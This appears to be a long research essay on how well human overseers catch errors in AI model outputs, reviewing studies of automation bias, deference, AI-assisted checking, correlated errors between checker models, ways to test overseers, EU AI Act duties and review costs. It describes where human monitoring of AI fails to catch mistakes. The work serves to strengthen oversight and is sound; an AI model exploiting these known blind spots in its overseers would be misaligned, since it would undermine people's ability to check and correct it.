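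Practice is slow when errors are rare. If a model is wrong on one item in 100, an overseer has to check about 5,000 items to see 50 errors. An employer could instead build a practice set from past outputs whose correctness is known, with half of them wrong, so that an overseer sees 50 errors in 100 items. People who train on such a set may come to expect too many errors, so they would also need practice at the real rate before starting work. And if every member of a panel trains on the same set, they may all miss the same kinds of error. Giving each member a different part of the set would reduce this overlap but leave each of them somewhat less skilled.

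Long practice in a subject may protect people against model errors better than any short course about AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
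| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group caught more than twice as many of the wrong suggestions as the least experienced, but still missed more than half. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. A 20-hour course can't provide that much experience, and junior radiologists may never get it if AI does the reading they would have learned from.

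## Does an overseer stay independent after seeing the model's answer?

The radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw each suggestion before deciding, and some of those who followed a wrong one would probably have been right on their own. The workers in Shi and colleagues' study also caught far fewer errors when a model helped them. Testing people alone may therefore overstate how many errors they will catch at work, where the model's answer is usually already on the screen.

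Automation bias affects overseers who hardly check an answer, and confirmation bias affects those who do check. An overseer may also reasonably defer to the model because it is usually right.

Suppose an overseer is 65 percent sure that the answer to a question is "yes", then learns that a model that is right 75 percent of the time answered "no". If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of "no" are 0.75 × 0.35 to 0.25 × 0.65, or about 1.6 to 1, so the overseer should switch. On yes-or-no questions, people who want to be right as often as possible should keep an answer the model contradicts only when their confidence in it exceeds the model's accuracy. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, they should give up any such answer they hold with less than 95 percent confidence, even though some of those answers will be correct.

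More care or better pay will not stop overseers from deferring to the model, since a careful person would defer to get the most answers right. An employer who wants independent judgement has to ask overseers for their own view of the item rather than their best final answer.

### Consulting a model that is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who knew that a model was right most of the time but not always. In Study 1, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They gave their own answer with a probability, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants also read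 model-written arguments for both answers before questioning GPT-3.5.

| Who answered | Right |
|---|---|
| People before consulting the model | 55% |
| People after consulting it, without the arguments | 69% |
| People after consulting it, with arguments for both answers | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

Talking to the model made people more accurate, but they would have done at least as well by copying its answer every time.

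Each of the 192 people had one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of them (37.5 percent) answered it correctly. Even that rate overstates how well people caught errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation, contrary to its earlier answer. Another 12 came from slips in entering the answer, outside knowledge or apparent guesses. In the remaining 40, or 21 percent of the model's errors, people had caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the right answer from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong.

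People who had read arguments for both answers did better on the question the model got wrong, with no clear loss on the others. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the gain in overall accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. The same people had worse Brier scores (0.376 compared with 0.329) because they were less confident in the model's answers, most of which were right. Ranking people by Brier score would therefore have favored the group that caught fewer errors.

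### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Study 2 gave people more time and let them use the web. The researchers hired 106 freelancers who had done a short version of the task well, and paid them $17.50 a question for 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes searching online for the correct one. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48. Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

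The list did not help, as people who had it were right 73 percent of the time and people without it 74 percent. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39 percent of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened among later participants, who earned a bonus of $15 for each correct answer. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the published version, quotes several people who took a lack of contradiction as proof that the answer was right. One had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". A wrong legal answer may quote a rule correctly and then misapply it, so someone who checks only the quotation is reassured.

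Finding nothing wrong is some evidence that an answer is right, so a rise in confidence can be reasonable in a single case. But confidence should not rise on average across wrong answers. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction for 30 percent of wrong answers and 5 percent of right ones. Someone who starts out 75 percent confident should rise to about 80 percent after finding nothing and fall to 33 percent after finding a contradiction. Averaged over wrong answers, their confidence should fall to about 66 percent.

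The freelancers' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead. They may have given too much weight to whatever agreed with GPT-4, or the pages they found may have been misleading. Misleading pages would be a harder problem for oversight, because a model could have learned the same mistake from them.

Another ten freelancers did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they too were right 73 percent of the time. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who saw GPT-4's answer without the list. Two of the ten scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106, and two others scored only 50 and 58 percent. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points on 48 questions, so some of these differences are probably real. The person who scored 90 percent must have correctly answered at least seven of the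 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong.

Seeing the model's answer may have moved the scores of both strong and weak researchers towards the model's own 75 percent. Ten people are too few to be sure, and they were not randomly assigned. If the pattern holds, showing everyone the answer helps the weakest overseers but lowers the scores of the strongest, who are the ones worth selecting.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

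These results look worse than those of a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who consulted a model beat both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its transcripts and found that cross-examining the model, which was supposed to expose its errors, was associated with worse answers on factual exam questions. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and they did best when they sent none.

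Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy can make the pair more accurate than either alone, even if the person never spots a flaw in the model's reasoning. The evidence is indirect, since hard questions would also lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers. The strategy also doesn't explain why people and the model did well together on a reading test, where participants had five minutes for a long story and could rarely have known the answer beforehand.

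The strategy becomes less useful as models improve. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions and accepts the model's answers to the other 70.

| Questions answered correctly | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| By the model, on the 30 the person knows | 24 | 29 |
| By the model, on the other 70 | 51 | 66 |
| By the model alone, in total | 75 | 95 |
| By the person and model together | 81 | 96 |

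The person corrects six of the weaker model's errors and one of the stronger model's. If a later model gets all 30 right, the person will approve everything it says, so their approval won't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. An overseer can catch errors on the other 70 questions only by recognising a bad argument without already knowing the answer. Most participants in these studies could not do that, but they were lay people judging specialist subjects, and Recchia and colleagues caution that experts might do better.

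### Who resists?

People's attitudes to AI make some difference to how well they check its answers. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, and four of the seven they used for scoring were wrong. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a questionnaire about AI and automation. Sceptics caught more errors than those who viewed AI more favourably. They also disputed more correct figures, but were more accurate overall.

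The sceptics may have been more accurate because more than half the figures were wrong, which favours people who object more often. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten, most of the sceptics' extra objections could have been to correct figures, and they might have been less accurate than everyone else.

A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, and neither did starting with three wrong figures instead of three right ones. People objected less when they had to supply the correct figure each time. The type of error mattered far more. People caught 82 percent of slips such as mistyped digits, but 31 percent of errors they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules.

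General reasoning ability does not reliably predict an overseer's accuracy either. In Recchia and colleagues' Study 1, numeracy correlated weakly with accuracy (0.25), and scores on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers had no clear relationship with it.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, compared how well 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates for 15 conditions. Neither years of experience, specialising in chest imaging, having used AI tools nor skill without AI predicted who would improve with the AI's help, although radiologists who were better on their own generally remained better with help.

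Radiologists can improve on average with AI help and still be misled by its errors. When the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the truth on a 100-point scale, its help reduced the radiologists' own errors by an average of 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, their errors grew by 17 points. Only 371 readings had such bad estimates, compared with 176,130 with good ones, so a radiologist's average improvement is a very poor measure of how they handled the bad ones.

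Yu and colleagues also showed that regression to the mean can make AI appear to have helped radiologists who were merely unlucky without it. When the researchers measured skill and improvement on the same cases, weaker radiologists seemed to gain much more from AI, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases.

Two reviews, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* and *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, report that less experienced readers often gain more from AI. In the cancer review, many of the groups compared had only one reader. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that dermatologists' experience was unrelated to how much they gained when an AI explained its predictions. Most such gains come from good advice, which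 beginners have more to gain from, so these results don't show who resists bad advice.

More recent work measured the effects of right and wrong advice separately. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 pictures each person saw. The table shows how much its advice changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

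| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer and its confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| The answer, with parts of the picture highlighted | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| The answer, with similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| The answer, with a language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with the answer alone, a language model's explanation raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. The explanation would therefore raise overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58 percent of the time, even though people caught fewer of the AI's errors.

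In a harder task, 153 primary care physicians named skin conditions from photographs, and wrong advice did not reduce their accuracy. Medical students given the same task deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department. Xu suggests there that experts can check an explanation against what they know, while less experienced people treat it as part of the evidence.

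The physicians' resilience is less impressive than it sounds, because their first diagnosis without help was right only 11.5 percent of the time, which left few correct answers for wrong advice to change. The comparison with students is more useful, and it fits the mammogram experiment, in which experience mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong. Yu and colleagues' result is compatible with both, because experience may help people resist bad advice even if it does little to help them benefit from good advice.

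### Changing what the overseer sees, and when

In the dermatology experiments, Xu and colleagues also randomly varied whether people judged a picture before or after seeing the AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they saw the suggestion before judging the picture.

Having overseers answer before they see the model's answer only partly protects their independence. Everyone in Recchia and colleagues' studies answered first, and they still moved towards the model's answer when it was wrong. But an organisation can record the overseer's first answer. If it differs from the model's, someone else can check the item, even if the overseer later agrees with the model. This process takes longer than reviewing the model's answer because overseers must work through every item themselves.

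Showing people more information may not help them spot an AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave advice that was right 75 percent of the time. The fullest display explained the advice and broke it down by type of input. With this display, people followed 77.4 percent of the correct advice, up from 67.8 percent with the simplest display, but overrode only 35.4 percent of the wrong advice, down from 43.8 percent. Overall accuracy rose by five points. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people told correct advice from wrong advice, rose only from about 0.31 to 0.38, so people had mostly become more willing to agree.

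*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 plan from Google DeepMind, warns that people "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), also at Google DeepMind, tested the alternative of showing people the evidence and leaving the verdict to them. Workers recruited through Prolific checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker helped them, and different groups saw different parts of its work.

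The researchers focused on the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least sure about. Workers without help were right on 71.3 percent of the sentences it judged correctly and 61.5 percent of those it got wrong. Workers who saw its search results and quotations from web pages, but not its verdict, were right on 79.3 and 64.0 percent, respectively. This evidence made them better at telling the fact-checker's errors from its correct judgements, raising their sensitivity from about 0.85 to 1.18. When workers also saw its reasoning and verdict, they were right on 86 percent of the sentences it judged correctly, but did significantly worse than unaided workers on those it got wrong.

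Another group saw an argument for "accurate" and an argument for "inaccurate". Seeing both neither helped nor hurt, unlike the arguments for both answers in Recchia and colleagues' Study 1. Jain and colleagues suggest that their workers may have ignored the arguments.

When people with evidence judged the 280 sentences the fact-checker was unsure about, and its verdict was used for the rest, 91.3 percent of all 1,918 verdicts were right, compared with 87.7 percent for the fact-checker alone. But more than half of the fact-checker's errors, about 125 of 236, were on sentences it was surer about, which no person checked.

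Help that benefits beginners can evidently hinder skilled overseers. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Evidence no longer improved the workers' judgements of the uncertain sentences, and seeing the full output with verdicts and confidence made those judgements worse. Some weaker workers may have dropped out in between, so practice might not explain the whole rise in accuracy.

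### Warnings from other models

A general warning that AI makes mistakes may not be enough to keep an overseer independent. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which such a warning lowered people's trust in AI as a source but did not stop specific false statements from influencing their reasoning.

Warnings about particular answers look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the 2026 trial mentioned earlier, 72 physicians trained in using AI assessed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light.

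Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. If the warnings made no difference on the three cases with sound advice, the gain on the cases with flawed advice was about 15 points. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped.

The rating for each case was the average from three models of different families, so it can serve as a warning only for errors that those models don't all tend to share. The trial was a favourable test in this respect because its errors came from the researchers, and the rating models had no particular reason to make the same ones. But models often share the errors they make on their own, as Kim and colleagues found.

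Suppose other models check a model's answers and mark each one for a physician with a red light as a warning or a green light. The physician catches 40 percent of the model's errors without the lights, 70 percent of those marked red and 20 percent of those marked green. If every error is marked red, the physician catches 70 percent. If the other models share half of the errors and mark those green, the physician catches only 45 percent. Out of 100 errors, the physician then misses 55, including 40 that all the models share and for which independent human judgement was the only remaining check.

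## How could one test people for resistance to a model's errors?

An organisation could adapt Cooke's method to find overseers who are right where models are wrong. The seed questions could be real outputs of the model the overseers will check, including many that are wrong. Cooke's studies did not use seeds this way, so this design is an inference from his method and the evidence on error overlap.

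### What the test would contain

A candidate could judge 50 outputs in random order, 25 wrong and 25 right. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs the candidate rejects, and the false override rate is the share of right outputs the candidate rejects. A candidate who rejects everything has a sensitivity (d′) of zero, as does one who approves everything.

d′ has no finite value when either rate is 0 or 100 percent. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds half to each count and one to each total. The correction can mislead when the two groups of outputs differ in size. With 25 wrong outputs and 75 right ones, a person who approved everything would get a d′ of 0.41, slightly above the score of about 0.38 for unaided people in Shi and colleagues' study. A tester who wants errors to be as rare as they are at work could keep the two scored groups the same size and add extra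 correct outputs that are not scored.

The test should show candidates the model's answer as they would see it on the job, because working well alone and working well with AI are partly different abilities. Riedl and Weidmann's *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) analysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. The two abilities correlated at 0.64 at most, so more than half of the variation in one was not explained by the other.

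In conversations where people could question the AI, those who worked well with it on questions it could solve alone also tended to do so on questions it couldn't, with a correlation of 0.80. This suggests a fairly general skill, which would make testing easier. But an overseer who approves finished outputs is more like the people in an experiment that Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed, who received fixed advice and could not reply. People with advice did worse than people without it on every question the AI got wrong. They also differed in how readily they deferred, in some tasks nearly as much as in how well they judged.

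An employer hiring several overseers should also check which errors each candidate catches. Suppose P catches 12 of the 25, Q catches 11 and R catches 8. If P also caught everything Q did, hiring Q as well would catch no more errors, whereas R might catch eight that P missed and bring the total to 20. Cooke's weights would not show this overlap, because they score each expert separately.

### The nearest existing test

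The closest published attempt appears to be the SIAA Standard, a commercial test of how well people work with an AI assistant, including how well they check its output. Peh and colleagues, who designed the test, reviewed earlier approaches and found none that combined a live AI, realistic work and evidence that the AI could not pass the tasks by itself.

Their main worry is a candidate who pastes the task into the AI and submits whatever comes back. They call the success rate of the best such low-effort strategy the task's *AI floor*, and estimate it by running the strategy many times before any candidate sees the task. Five runs without a success show only that the floor is probably below 45 percent, and 29 are needed to show that it is probably below 10 percent. A task with a floor of 50 percent gives a third as much information about people whose ability is close to its difficulty as a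 task with no floor, so a test would need three such tasks to replace one with no floor.

The same check would be useful for seed questions, because a candidate could ask the model to review its own answer. If the model often noticed its mistake the second time, the question would mostly test the model rather than the candidate. In Peh and colleagues' grading trials, only one of 155 candidates who simply copied the AI reached the passing standard. This shows that the test can screen out copying, but not that people who pass it catch more errors at work.

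### The best score may be luck

Suppose 100 candidates take the test and each has a true catch rate of 30 percent, a little below the 36 to 37 percent that Shi and colleagues measured for committees of three people working without help. Candidates will catch an average of 7.5 of the 25 errors. The best of the 100 will typically catch 13 or 14, or about 54 percent, by luck alone. On 25 new errors, that person should expect to catch 7.5.

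A second test therefore matters even when some candidates really are better. Suppose 10 of the 100 candidates have a true catch rate of 50 percent, the other 90 have a rate of 30 percent, and the pass mark is 12 out of 25.

| Selection rule | Better candidates who pass (of 10) | Ordinary candidates who pass (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 12 of 25 on one test | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| At least 12 of 25 on each of two tests | 4.3 | 0.2 |
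| At least 23 of 50 on both tests together | 7.6 | 1.1 |

After one test, more than a third of those who pass are ordinary candidates who got lucky. Requiring a pass on both tests removes nearly all of these lucky candidates but also rejects more than half of the better ones. Adding the two scores works better, although everyone then has to take both tests. Luck matters even more when choosing the best pair of overseers, since 100 candidates form 4,950 possible pairs.

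Two tests need 50 model errors. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, the tester has to check about 1,000 outputs to find that many.

### Some of the errors may not be errors

Mistakes in the answer key become a serious problem when a tester deliberately collects disagreements between the key and the model, because a candidate who shared the key's mistakes would look like an excellent overseer. Suppose a model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 2 percent of questions at random. The tester will then mark about 19 of the model's 950 right answers as wrong, so more than a quarter of the apparent errors will be mistakes in the key. If the key is only 90 percent accurate, the minimum that Shi and colleagues set for their datasets, about two thirds of this model's apparent errors will be false.

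Shi and colleagues kept only eight of the more than forty datasets they reviewed, partly because many lacked reliable answers.

Questions of judgement may have no clear answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined errors that an AI judge made on tasks such as rating how engaging a reply was. The raters had been unanimous in only 10 of the 72 sampled errors on items that several people had rated. Some of the other 62 may be cases where reasonable people disagree. Before using an apparent error as a seed, a tester should have specialists confirm it without telling them which answer came from the model.

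### When the model changes

A new model may no longer make the errors in the test. Peh and colleagues treat any change of model as a new version of the test. They would recheck every task and drop those the new model can pass alone. They also warn that rewording a task can change how well a model does on it, even when people find both wordings equally hard. A tester who rewords tasks to stop candidates from sharing answers would therefore have to run the model on them again.

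When a new model replaces the old one, the number of planted errors that remain useful for testing depends on how many of them the new model also makes. If the old model is wrong on 200 of 1,000 questions and its successor on 100, the two could share anywhere from 0 to 100 errors.

| Correlation between the models' errors | Old errors the successor repeats | Successor's errors that are new | Seeds left out of 25 |
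|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 92 | 8 | about 12 |
| 0.3 | 56 | 44 | 7 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the surviving seeds would represent the new model's errors well, but the tester would need to find an equal number of new ones. At 0.3, the surviving seeds would also leave out almost half of the new model's errors.

Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested whether people and models could recognise synthetic legal evidence. Across 999 images, it found correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 among four models, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. These figures suggest that many seeded errors could carry over from one model to another. But they compare models on the same questions, and organisations often give a better model harder work, where it may make kinds of errors that the old test didn't include.

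### Errors nobody has found

Someone has to notice an error before it can be used in a test, so the test will contain too few of the errors that people tend to miss. Ecologists estimate how many animals they have missed by comparing two separate searches, and a tester could do the same with two reviewers. If one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30 and 24 are on both lists, they have found 46 between them. Assuming they search independently and all errors are equally easy to find, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24, or 50, so both reviewers missed about 4.

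Suppose the outputs contain another 30 errors that rest on a misconception both reviewers share. Neither reviewer finds any of them, so the estimate stays at 50 although the true number is 80. A test built from the 46 known errors would include none of these 30, which are the errors an unusual overseer would be most valuable for catching.

Outcomes that do not depend on a reviewer's beliefs can reveal some of these errors. A biopsy may overturn a diagnosis that the model and several doctors accepted, and a program may crash after everyone has approved it. A tester could use such cases as test items after removing anything that reveals the outcome. This takes time, and some kinds of work never produce a clear outcome.

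### Scoring people by agreement with their peers

Forecasting researchers can assess people before outcomes are known by scoring how close each forecaster's probabilities are to the group's average. In their review, Atanasov and Himmelstein rank such measures just behind past accuracy. The method works because averaging cancels out independent errors. If five people are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 84 percent of the time. Someone who often agrees with the majority is therefore probably accurate.

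The method fails when most people make the same mistake. Suppose five people judge ten of a model's answers, and two of those answers rest on a popular misconception. Four people, A to D, believe it and approve both answers, while E rejects them. On the other eight answers, each person makes one mistake, and no two people make it on the same answer.

| | Agrees with the majority | Actually right | Misconceptions caught |
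|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D (each) | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 2 |
| E | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 2 |

Scoring by agreement ranks E last, although E is the most accurate and the only one who catches either misconception. Adding more people would not help if most of them held the same misconceptions.

For *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate educational videos. One video wrongly described DNA copying as part of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Cells copy their DNA before meiosis begins. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. An AI judge noticed the mistake. If raters were scored on how well they agreed with each other, a thirteenth rater who also noticed it would have lost points.

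Testing applicants for agreement with an employer's staff has the same weakness. OpenAI chose the people whose ratings trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. Selecting for agreement makes sense when the researchers are setting policy, such as what counts as sensitive content, because their view defines the right answer. On questions of fact, it favours applicants who share the researchers' misconceptions.

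Agreement scores can still help an employer spot people who answer carelessly, since a careless person disagrees with others on easy items too. When someone disagrees only occasionally and gives a specific reason, the employer should look up the answer before counting the disagreement against them. The answer to the question about meiosis, for example, would have been in a biology textbook.

### Planting errors

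A tester who doesn't know the correct answers can still test people by putting errors into the material. Dong and colleagues did this with their AI judge, which scored each video from 1 to 5 on ten aspects of its teaching. The 12 experts first gave their own scores, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that any scores had been changed.

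The experts caught 44 percent of the 26 planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the AI's correct scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.13. They caught 29 percent of two-point errors, 41 percent of three-point errors and 55 percent of four-point errors. They caught undeserved praise more often (51 percent) than undeserved criticism (40 percent). The catch rate therefore depends heavily on which errors the tester plants, so it isn't a general measure of the experts' skill. Each expert faced only 26 planted errors, which is too few to tell reliably who was best.

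Planted errors may be easier to catch than a model's own. Dong and colleagues altered 34 scores but dropped eight because the experts' consensus was unclear or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. Dropping them made the results easier to interpret but removed cases like the one about meiosis. Testers also have to recognize an error to plant it, so planted errors cannot reproduce the testers' own misconceptions.

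Even obvious planted errors can help identify people who are not paying attention. *SWI* (2025) hired online workers to judge a language model's stated plans for solving problems and included one deliberately reversed plan in each batch. About 60 percent of the workers rated it as coherent. An employer could exclude people who miss planted errors, then test the rest on errors the model actually made.

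### The paired-error audit for hospitals

Amoei and colleagues propose a similar comparison for hospitals considering a language model. Clinicians record a diagnosis and plan for each case before seeing the model's output. The hospital runs the model on the same information, scores both against a reference standard agreed in advance, and sorts the cases into the four possible outcomes. It then repeats the audit with clinicians using the model, because the first round can't measure how much they will defer to it.

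In a worked example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. The clinician therefore catches 60 of the model's 75 errors (80 percent) and wrongly disputes 80 of its 925 correct answers (8.6 percent). If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases, so the 15 observed are 2.1 times the expected number. A hospital that limits shared errors to 1.2 times the expected number would reject the model.

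That rule needs far more data than most hospitals have. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass only 3 percent of audits with 1,000 cases and 60 percent of those with 20,000, because the number of shared errors is so small that chance easily pushes it above the limit. The catch rate is easier to estimate. In the example, its plausible range is roughly 70 to 87 percent, which could be precise enough to decide whether the clinicians are useful overseers.

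The audit describes a hospital's clinicians as a group. Comparing individuals in the same way would require each clinician to judge about 1,000 cases to face 75 model errors, which is a good reason to use a test with a higher share of errors. Amoei and colleagues call for a new audit after any major change of model, and know of no hospital that has published such a breakdown for its own cases.

### What EU law requires of overseers

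The EU AI Act does not require employers to test how well overseers find errors. Under Article 14, overseers of high-risk systems must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26, as given on the European Commission's page, adds a general requirement that they have competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

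These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit decisions, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

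The amendment also weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that oversight in the legal sense requires the capacity to intervene effectively, not just a person in a position to intervene. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, agrees in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) that the law demands this capacity, but thinks regulators can't observe it. Regulators can see that a company appointed and trained someone, which is poor evidence that the person can catch errors. Bauer proposes a contract under which the provider pays if oversight fails.

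A test on known model errors would measure part of that capability before anything goes wrong. The Commission has to write guidelines on applying both articles and could recommend such a test in them. Until it does, a company can document that it trained its overseers and never find out how many of the model's errors they catch.

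## How many decisions could such overseers cover?

If a company's model produces one million outputs a month and one person spends a minute reviewing each, the reviews take about 16,700 hours a month, which is full-time work for roughly 100 people. If only 2 percent of candidates qualify, the share the Good Judgment Project picked as superforecasters, the company must screen about 5,000 people to find 100. The 2 percent is a placeholder, since nobody has measured how many people would make good overseers.

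| Outputs checked | People per output | Minutes each | Hours a month | Full-time reviewers | Candidates to screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 | 16,700 | 100 | 5,000 |
| All | 3 | 1 | 50,000 | 300 | 15,000 |
| All | 1 | 10 | 167,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| All | 3 | 10 | 500,000 | 3,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 percent | 1 | 1 | 167 | 1 | 50 |
| 1 percent | 3 | 10 | 5,000 | 30 | 1,500 |

These figures are for reviewers who do nothing but review for 167 hours a month. If they reviewed for five hours a day, the same work would take about 160 people instead of 100.

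Screening also takes time. If each candidate takes two tests of 50 outputs, finding one overseer among 50 candidates requires 5,000 test judgements. These take as long as half a month of the overseer's later work if each judgement takes a minute, or five months if each takes ten minutes.

Longer reviews may not be worth the money. In Shi and colleagues' study, AI help that made people much slower did not consistently make them more accurate. Larger committees did help. Some of the study's early data had about seven unaided answers per factual question instead of three, and those committees looked better simply because more people had voted.

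### What the hours cost

Shi and colleagues paid their online workers $15 for about an hour. Specialists who grade AI answers earn far more. Mercor, which recruits them, advertised jobs at $10 to $150 an hour and gave its average rate as $86, according to Fortune (2026). It has listed emergency physicians at $100 to $200 and software engineers at $70 to $110. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* estimates that AI trainers in general earned an average of $31 an hour in early 2026.

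One person spending a minute on each of a million outputs would therefore cost about $250,000 a month at the online workers' rate and $1.4 million at Mercor's average. Three people spending ten minutes each would cost $7.5 million or $43 million. Checking only 1 percent of outputs this way would cost $75,000 or $430,000. These sums exclude management, recruitment fees and screening, and people with a proven catch rate could probably charge more.

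Finding enough overseers is also a problem. Fortune reports that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. A company would have to screen five times as many people for the most demanding arrangement in the table. AI developers already compete for the same people. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, describe firms that supply lawyers, doctors and PhD holders to grade models' answers. One such firm, Handshake, was earning at a rate of nearly $1 billion a year from this work.

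### Rare errors are easier to miss

A person who does well on a test may catch a smaller share of errors at work, because errors are rarer there. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

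*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons between rare and more common targets from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their sensitivity (d′) hardly changed. Professionals showed the effect about as strongly as novices. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be smaller than the published one.

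Suppose overseer Y catches 60 percent of errors and disputes 23 percent of correct answers on a test where half the outputs are wrong. If only 1 percent of outputs at work are wrong, and Y becomes more reluctant to dispute answers to the same degree as participants in Wolfe's experiment, Y would catch about 24 percent of errors and dispute 5 percent of correct answers. Some of this reluctance is sensible, because Y would dispute 38 correct answers for every error caught at the original rates, compared with about 19 after the shift.

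Most of these studies used images or simple shapes, whereas overseers read answers and code, so the size of the drop could differ. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in studies that told people after every item whether they were right. Many overseers don't get such feedback, which may protect them a little. But in training, the quick feedback that helps people learn what errors look like may also teach them that errors are rare.

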